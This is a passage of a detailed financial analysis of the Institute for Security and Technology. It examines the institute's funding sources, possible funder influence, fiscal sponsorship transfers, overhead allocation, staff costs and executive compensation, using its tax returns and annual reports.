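Foundation records leave out most government and corporate money, which makes up part of the untraced third. Government grants were 21% of IST's contributions in 2024. The line for these grants on the return includes money from foreign governments and doesn't name any government. IST's supporter lists include the German and Swiss foreign ministries in 2022, 2023 and 2025, and the US State Department in 2022.

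Some government money reaches IST through other organisations. In *Ransomware Task Force Announces New Funding and Partners for 2024 and Beyond* (2024), IST thanked the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise for support backed by Spain's foreign ministry and the State Department. A search for direct government grants to IST could miss this money. Government funding seems to have fallen in 2025, since IST's total income other than non-government grants was only $401,650.

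Companies rarely publish what they give, but the May 2023 announcement allows a rough estimate. IST reported just over $2.29 million in support for its digital security work that year, including $1 million each from Hewlett and Newmark. The remaining $290,000 or so presumably came from the task force's other backers: Amazon Web Services, Banco Santander, Bank of America, Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and one organisation whose name IST has redacted. They would have given an average of under $50,000 each, and together about 6% of IST's revenue for the year. This estimate doesn't include Google's or Meta's support for IST.

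### Funding and independence

IST advises governments on technology while taking money from companies that sell it. These companies could influence its conclusions, or make it reluctant to study subjects that might embarrass them. In its *Intellectual Independence Policy*, IST promises to keep control of sponsored work and to accept money only from donors who don't try to influence its research or recommendations. The policy sets no limit on how much a company can give and doesn't commit IST to publishing the amounts.

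IST also says in the policy that it doesn't lobby or "adopt or advocate positions on particular matters". The second claim is hard to reconcile with its 2025 annual report, which describes IST's recommendations to a congressional working group for adding cybersecurity to a federal fund for school internet access. Those recommendations weren't necessarily lobbying, since US tax law doesn't count some kinds of advice to lawmakers as lobbying. Charities report whether they lobbied in Part IV of the return and, if they did, give details in Schedule C.

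The financial records can show how much IST depends on a funder and what a grant was for, but not whether a funder saw a draft or asked for changes, or whether IST avoided a subject for fear of losing money. For example, the 2023 report on access to AI models warned about open models. This was awkward for Meta, an IST supporter that released its own models openly, but convenient for companies that kept theirs closed, so the warning doesn't prove or disprove corporate influence.

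The grant behind the report better illustrates how funding can shape the choice of subject. McGovern gave the money for mitigating the risks of open-source AI, so the project focused on risk from the start. IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, defended that focus by saying the benefits of openness were already well known. The grant's purpose line doesn't show whether McGovern or IST chose the subject, because foundations often take such wording from the applicant's proposal. The proposal and the grant agreement would be better evidence. Companies can also influence research without paying for it, and staff from leading AI labs took part in the working sessions behind the report.

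## What was spent on programs, sponsored projects and staff

IST received some of its money as a fiscal sponsor and later passed it on to other organisations. These sums are large enough to skew the figures for 2022 and 2024, so comparisons of spending between years are more useful without them.

### The sponsored projects

In 2022 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) took in $1,132,738 under fiscal sponsorship and paid out $657,738 to the Ukraine Defense Fund, the recipient named in Schedule I of its return. The fund, a charity founded that year, sends supplies to Ukrainian forces, regional governments and civilian groups, and helps arrange transfers of non-lethal technology, according to Deep Tech Week's *Ukraine Defense Fund* page. New charities often use a sponsor until the IRS recognises their tax exemption, which is probably why the donations went through IST. The transfer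 equalled 29% of the $2,293,200 in revenue that Cause IQ lists for the fund.

IST still held $475,000 of sponsored money at the end of 2022 and made no grants in 2023. In 2024 it sent $455,000 to Metaculus, which runs a forecasting website, and Siviq lists the purpose as "Fiscal Sponsorship Funds". The two amounts are close, so the Metaculus money was probably what remained from 2022, when IST and Metaculus worked together on forecasts about AI and nuclear weapons. In Schedule I, IST marked the year's other two recipients as 501(c)(3) organisations, but not Metaculus. If Metaculus isn't a charity, that would explain why it needed a charity to receive donations on its behalf.

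Taking out the sponsored money gives these figures:

| | On the return | Without sponsored money |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 revenue | $4,408,210 | $3,275,472 |
| 2022 expenses | $2,667,709 | $2,009,971 |
| 2022 surplus | +$1,740,501 | +$1,265,501 |
| 2024 expenses | $4,436,894 | $3,981,894 |
| 2024 deficit | −$848,916 | −$393,916 |

On this basis IST's revenue grew by 46% in 2023, compared with 9% on the returns. The last row is correct only if none of the Metaculus money arrived in 2024. IST's revenue table for that year has no line for sponsorship, which supports this but doesn't prove it. If none of the money did arrive that year, the payment to Metaculus accounts for more than half of the 2024 deficit. Moving the $1 million December gift into 2024 as well would produce a surplus of $606,084.

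IST also made $261,580 in grants in 2024 that it did not label as fiscal sponsorship. The Shadowserver Foundation, which tracks malicious activity on the internet, received $137,500, and the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) received $124,080. IST described the grants as portions of the "CNP VN funds". CNP is almost certainly Craig Newmark Philanthropies, and VN may be victim notification, the subject of a Ransomware Task Force working group. The entry for FIRST reads "First Portion", which more likely means FIRST's share than the first of several payments, since Shadowserver's entry reads "SF's portion".

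IST charges a management fee for handling money on behalf of others. It reported $25,000 in these fees in 2022 and attributed them to fiscal sponsorship. In 2024 it reported $140,209, equal to 20% of the money it passed on that year. Fiscal sponsors more often charge 5% to 10%, so some of the 2024 income was probably for other work.

### Programs, administration and fundraising

Most of the apparent yearly rise in programs' share of spending in IST's annual reports comes from how the reports present sponsored money. They list it as a separate category, which lowers the program share.

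| Year | Program share as published | Program share without sponsorship | Administration as published | Administration without sponsorship | Fundraising as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 65.2% | 86.7% | 6.2% | 8.2% | 3.8% |
| 2023 | 73.4% | 73.4% | 26.2% | 26.2% | 0.4% |
| 2024 | 74.5% | 82.7% | 11.6% | 12.9% | 3.9% |
| 2025 | 77.2% | 77.2% | 19.7% | 19.7% | 3.1% |

Without sponsorship, the program share falls, rises and falls again. It was highest in 2022, the year with the lowest published figure.

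Part IX of the return gives different shares because Form 990 counts sponsored money as program spending. According to Siviq, programs made up 89.5% of spending in 2022, administration 6.7% and fundraising 3.8%. In 2024 the shares were 86.9%, 9.1% and 4.0%. In both years, the annual report's program and sponsorship figures add up exactly to the return's program total.

The 2024 administration figures also reconcile exactly. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) reported $530,882 in its annual report and $402,352 on its return, and the $128,530 difference equals the year's donated services. IST therefore counted all of those services as administration, which made its overhead look higher. If it did the same in 2023, donated services account for $220,061 of the $700,212 that the *2023 IST Annual Report* gives for administration. That would leave about $480,000, or 19.6% of the expenses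 on the return, which is still more than double the 2024 share.

#### How much depends on allocation

A charity can charge the printing bill for a ransomware report directly to its ransomware program. Salaries, rent and software serve several purposes, so the charity has to divide them using a method such as timesheets or a fixed percentage. Two charities with identical costs can report quite different overheads because they divide these shared costs differently.

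Staff costs affect these shares most because they are so large. IST charged 86% of its 2024 salaries to programs. If it had moved 10% of its total staff costs from programs to administration, the program share on the return would have fallen from 86.9% to 80.5% and the administration share would have risen from 9.1% to 15.5%, with no change in the work itself.

IST allocated 86.0% of its two top executives' pay to programs, 7.8% to administration and 6.2% to fundraising, the same proportions it used for the rest of its staff. The two groups are unlikely to have divided their time identically, so IST seems to have worked out totals for the whole payroll and then split both pay lines in Part IX by the same percentages. The salaries charged to fundraising come to $148,750, exactly $20,000 more than the pay of IST's director of development, so the total may well reflect real people's jobs. But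 Part IX isn't evidence that the chief executive spent 6.2% of his time raising money.

IST charged 85% of its $60,256 in occupancy costs to administration, although most of the people using the space presumably worked on programs. If it had divided rent the way it divided salaries, administration's share of total spending would have been about one percentage point lower.

IST reported spending $9,930 on fundraising in 2023, or about a fifth of a cent for each dollar of the $4,658,374 it received in contributions. That figure seems too low. Staff must have spent time on proposals and donor meetings, and IST probably recorded most of this work as program or administrative expenses.

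IST paid outside fundraisers $16,500 in 2021 and $96,453 in 2022, according to ProPublica, and nothing in 2023 or 2024. The 2022 fees made up 95% of that year's fundraising costs, which included no salaries. By 2024, IST was paying its own director of development $128,750. The increase in fundraising costs from $101,891 in 2022 to $179,515 in 2024 therefore partly reflects a change in what IST counted as fundraising.

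For 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology reported $1,117,396 in administrative costs, more than twice the 2024 figure, while program spending rose by 29%. These figures are preliminary, and a change in how the institute divides salaries among spending categories could account for much of the increase. Part IX of the 2025 return should show whether the growth was in salaries, rent or professional fees.

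### What each program cost

Only the 2022 return gives a useful breakdown by program. In Part III, IST divided its spending among the three themes it used at the time, plus fiscal sponsorship:

| Program in 2022 | Main work | Cost | Share of IST's own program spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Digital Security | Ransomware and other cyber threats | $1,182,501 | 68.4% |
| Innovation and Catastrophic Risk | CATALINK and nuclear command systems | $332,028 | 19.2% |
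| Geopolitics of Technology | Digital threats to democracy, competition with China | $214,295 | 12.4% |
| Fiscal sponsorships | Money for other organisations | $658,488 | – |

The four figures add up to the program total in Part IX, so they account for all of IST's program spending. The sponsorship line is $750 higher than the payment to the Ukraine Defense Fund. Schedule I lists only recipients of more than $5,000, so the $750 probably went to another recipient.

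In Part III of its 2024 return, IST combined all three themes into one entry with a single cost of $3,855,027. The description reuses most of the 2022 wording and doesn't mention UnDisruptable27, which IST launched in August 2024, or the AI Risk Reduction Initiative.

AI spending can't be isolated in any year, because IST's AI work is spread across its themes. The nuclear program, for example, covered AI in command and control, and the only reference to AI in the 2022 and 2024 descriptions is a phrase about "technologies like deep learning" under that program. The 2024 annual report describes nine projects, four of them mainly about AI, but gives no cost for any of them. Counting projects wouldn't show how much was spent, because one might be a few workshops and another a team of full-time staff. Adding up AI grants wouldn't either, because grants record what funders gave, not what IST spent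 in a particular year. IST also didn't state what the Metaculus payment was for, so it's unclear whether it counts as AI spending.

A reader who needs the figure would have to ask IST for its project accounts or a funder for the financial report on its grant.

### Staff costs

Salaries are IST's largest expense. Executive pay and other salaries came to $2,392,068 in 2024, or 53.9% of all expenses (60.1% excluding sponsored projects). They made up 68.7% of expenses in 2023 and 44.6% in 2022. The low 2022 share is mostly due to the money for Ukraine.

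The total should also include benefits and payroll taxes. The last column below excludes all grants to other organisations, so it is the best one for comparing years.

| Year | Salaries | Benefits and payroll taxes | Total staff cost | Share of all expenses | Share of IST's own spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $1,189,455 | $159,186 | $1,348,641 | 50.6% | 67.1% |
| 2023 | $1,681,846 | $295,927 | $1,977,773 | 80.8% | 80.8% |
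| 2024 | $2,392,068 | $447,148 | $2,839,216 | 64.0% | 76.3% |

Staff costs more than doubled between 2022 and 2024. The number of employees rose from 16 to 25, and the average cost per employee rose from about $84,000 to $114,000. These averages are rough because the Form 990 headcount includes everyone who was on the payroll at any point in the year, even for only two months. Part of the increase came from retirement contributions, which were $77,795 in 2024 and were not listed separately in 2022.

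The staff total also leaves out consultants. In 2024 IST spent $455,161 on outside services other than accounting, up from $334,027 in 2022. One consultant, Pavneet Singh, received $102,500.

### Individual pay

Part VII of the return gives each person's pay in two main figures. Reportable compensation is roughly the taxable pay on an employee's annual wage statement, including any bonus. Other compensation is mostly benefits, such as health insurance and retirement contributions. The table gives both figures for Philip Reiner, the chief executive, and Megan Stifel, the chief strategy officer, whom IST first listed in 2022.

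| Year | Reiner, reportable | Reiner, other | Stifel, reportable | Stifel, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $137,973 | $0 | – | – |
| 2020 | $128,457 | $0 | – | – |
| 2021 | $173,549 | $0 | – | – |
| 2022 | $206,201 | $17,367 | $213,684 | $30,047 |
| 2023 | $265,153 | $36,073 | $244,908 | $32,843 |
| 2024 | $324,624 | $41,801 | $260,290 | $38,142 |

Reiner's reportable pay rose by 57% between 2022 and 2024, but his base salary rose by only 10%, to $226,624. In 2024 he also received $98,000 above his base salary. The round number suggests a bonus, but it could include other taxable payments. Schedule J would show which, because it lists the two in separate columns. Stifel received $42,500 above her base salary in 2024 and $35,000 in 2022. The 2022 payment is why she earned more than Reiner that year.

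Siviq's table confusingly lists Reiner's 2024 pay as $226,624 of "base" pay and $139,801 of "other" pay. The total of $366,425 is correct, but Siviq's "other" combines the $98,000 with his $41,801 of benefits, whereas "other compensation" on the return means only the benefits.

ProPublica's summaries do not calculate executive pay the same way every year. The 2022 figure of $467,298 includes the two executives' other compensation, while the figures for 2023 ($510,061) and 2024 ($584,914) do not. From 2022 to 2024, the executives' reportable pay rose by 39%, and their pay including benefits rose by 42%, but the summary figures show a rise of only 25%. The total staff cost in the earlier table is comparable across years because it always includes benefits. Adding the executives' other compensation to that total would count it twice.

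IST listed five other employees in 2024:

| Name | Position | Reportable pay |
|---|---|---|
| Steven Kelly | Chief trust officer | $229,830 |
| Eric Davis | Senior vice president | $167,749 |
| Emma Hollingsworth | Director of development and partnerships | $128,750 |
| Joshua Corman | Executive in residence, head of UnDisruptable27 | $111,667 |
| Elizabeth Vish | Senior director for international cyber engagement | $107,308 |

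These three, Reiner and Stifel were the only people IST paid more than $100,000 that year, compared with two in 2022. The amounts may not be full annual salaries, since anyone who joined or left during the year would have a lower figure. IST also reported no other compensation for any of the five, which is surprising because it spent $210,807 on staff benefits, so their full pay may be higher.

IST's board sets executive pay. Its outside members are unpaid and serve about an hour a week. The 2024 return lists nine outside members, but IST reported ten voting members and described all ten as independent. It also marked ten people as directors, so one of them must be a paid employee. The IRS doesn't treat paid employees as independent board members, so this looks like a mistake on the form.

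Eli Sugarman, who leads Hewlett's new $100 million plan, was an unpaid member of IST's board in 2022, 2023 and 2024. If he is still on the board, any application by IST to that plan would give him a conflict of interest. IST reported that it has a conflict-of-interest policy and monitors compliance through regular board meetings.
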